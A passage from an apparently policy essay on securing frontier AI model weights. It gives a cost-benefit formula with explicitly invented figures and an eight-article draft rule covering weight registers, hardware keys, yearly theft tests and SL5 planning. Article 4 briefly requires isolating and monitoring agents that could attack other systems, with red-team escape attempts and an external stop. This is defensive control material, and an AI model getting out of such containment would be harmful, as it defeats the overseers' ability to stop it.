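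The best order depends on the control. Let C be the cost of adopting it, w the probability that it works, and D the harm it would prevent in a year, on average, if it does. Suppose a year of testing would settle the question. By waiting, the government saves C if the control turns out to be useless but gives up a year's protection if it turns out to work. Requiring it at once is then better if

w × D > (1 − w) × C

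The following figures are invented.

| Control | w | C | D | w × D | (1 − w) × C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware keys | 95% | $5 million | $100 million | $95 million | $0.25 million |
| Confidential computing | 50% | $500 million | $100 million | $50 million | $250 million |
| Confidential computing, if a theft would be ten times as harmful | 50% | $500 million | $1,000 million | $500 million | $250 million |

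Waiting makes no sense for the keys, since the government would learn almost nothing new from a year of study. For confidential computing, waiting makes sense unless a theft would be extremely harmful. This is one reason people who expect catastrophic misuse of stolen models want strict rules sooner, even when they agree with others about how well a control works. Waiting also helps only if someone does the testing. Otherwise, the government will face the same choice a year later with no new information.

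SL5 facilities don't fit the formula, because a government can't get their protection immediately, however much it spends. If they take three years to build and a lab turns out to need one in 2029, the decision to prepare has to come in 2026. Preparing costs far less than building. A lab can choose a suitable site, ask for security features in the next generation of chips, and begin to vet staff, then stop if the danger doesn't appear. But plans that exist only on paper may turn out to be worthless, so Nevo also wants real pilot facilities.

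### A draft rule

A rule for AI labs could combine a few fixed measures with a named attacker, a way to substitute better measures, and a date by which the measures expire. It might read as follows:

1. This rule applies to any company that spends at least $100 million a year on computing power for frontier models or earns at least $500 million a year from AI.
2. The company must keep a register of every copy of its unreleased weights, including checkpoints, and of every person and program that can read them or grant access to them.
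3. It must protect every staff login with such access with a hardware key that a fake website can't defeat. It must log all access where the people using the weights can't alter the record. Two authorised people must approve any transfer of weights out of the protected systems.
4. Before it tests or trains an agent that could attack other systems, it must cut the environment off from the open internet and from its other systems, and have a team try to get out. It must monitor each run and be able to stop it from outside.
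5. Once a year, testers chosen by the agency will try to take the weights, with the skills and resources of ten experienced professionals who have several months and $1 million, and separately with the access of a dishonest employee. If they succeed, the company must repair the weakness and pass a new test. The agency may name a stronger attacker with two years' notice.
6. The agency must state the objective of each measure in articles 3 and 4. The company may use a different measure that meets the objective if it first sends the agency its reasons and test results. The agency may reject the substitute, with reasons.
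7. The company must file a plan for reaching SL5 that lists what it would need and how long each part would take. It must update the plan before it buys land or signs a lease for a new data centre.
8. Articles 3 and 4 expire after three years unless the agency publishes evidence that they still help. The other articles remain in force.

Article 5 takes its definition of the attacker from SL3 because commercial testers can imitate that attacker. Naming an intelligence agency instead would require government red teams, which are scarce. The draft would therefore leave labs exposed to attacks by states for some years, and article 7 would only shorten the time needed to change that.

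Most of the draft's requirements would cost little. A test with the budget set in article 5 might cost about $1 million, or 1% of computing costs for a company that just reaches the spending threshold. Repairs after a failed test could cost much more, but only at labs with inadequate defences. The thresholds, which come from Americans for Responsible Innovation, exclude universities and small firms, including any small firm that builds a highly capable model cheaply, even though a thief might well prefer to steal that firm's weights.

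A common minimum would also reduce the disadvantage that a careful lab now has against its American competitors. Foreign labs wouldn't have to comply, though, and article 4 could slow research on agents that need the internet to learn. A lab could use article 6 to propose a safer connection, such as a gateway that lets through only approved addresses. The country has to weigh the small delay against the chance that a foreign competitor catches up by stealing a model.

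People who worry about abuse of power will object more strongly to articles 5 and 6, because an agency could send its toughest testers to a company the president dislikes or reject that company's substitutes. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) notes that the government's AI testing centre still belongs to the Commerce Department, so it is fair to question the centre's independence. The draft doesn't let the agency decide which models a company may release, and it requires the agency to give reasons that a court can review. Unlike SAFE-AI, it doesn't let the agency halt training either. Without these powers, a rich lab could ignore a finding and pay the fines, unless they were as large as those in SAFE-AI.

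The expiry date in article 8 should keep the rule from becoming as outdated as the grid's password requirement did. But an agency without experts might renew the measures every three years without reviewing them, or let useful ones lapse because nobody had collected the evidence. At America's chemical plants, a missed deadline ended supervision altogether. That wouldn't happen here, because the register, the yearly test and the SL5 plan don't expire.

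The requirement to withstand a named attacker should stay useful longer than the list of measures. Nevo expects AI to make attackers with modest resources more dangerous, so $1 million will probably buy a more powerful attack in 2029 than today. Testers with the same budget could also use new AI tools, so the yearly test would get harder without anyone rewriting the rule.
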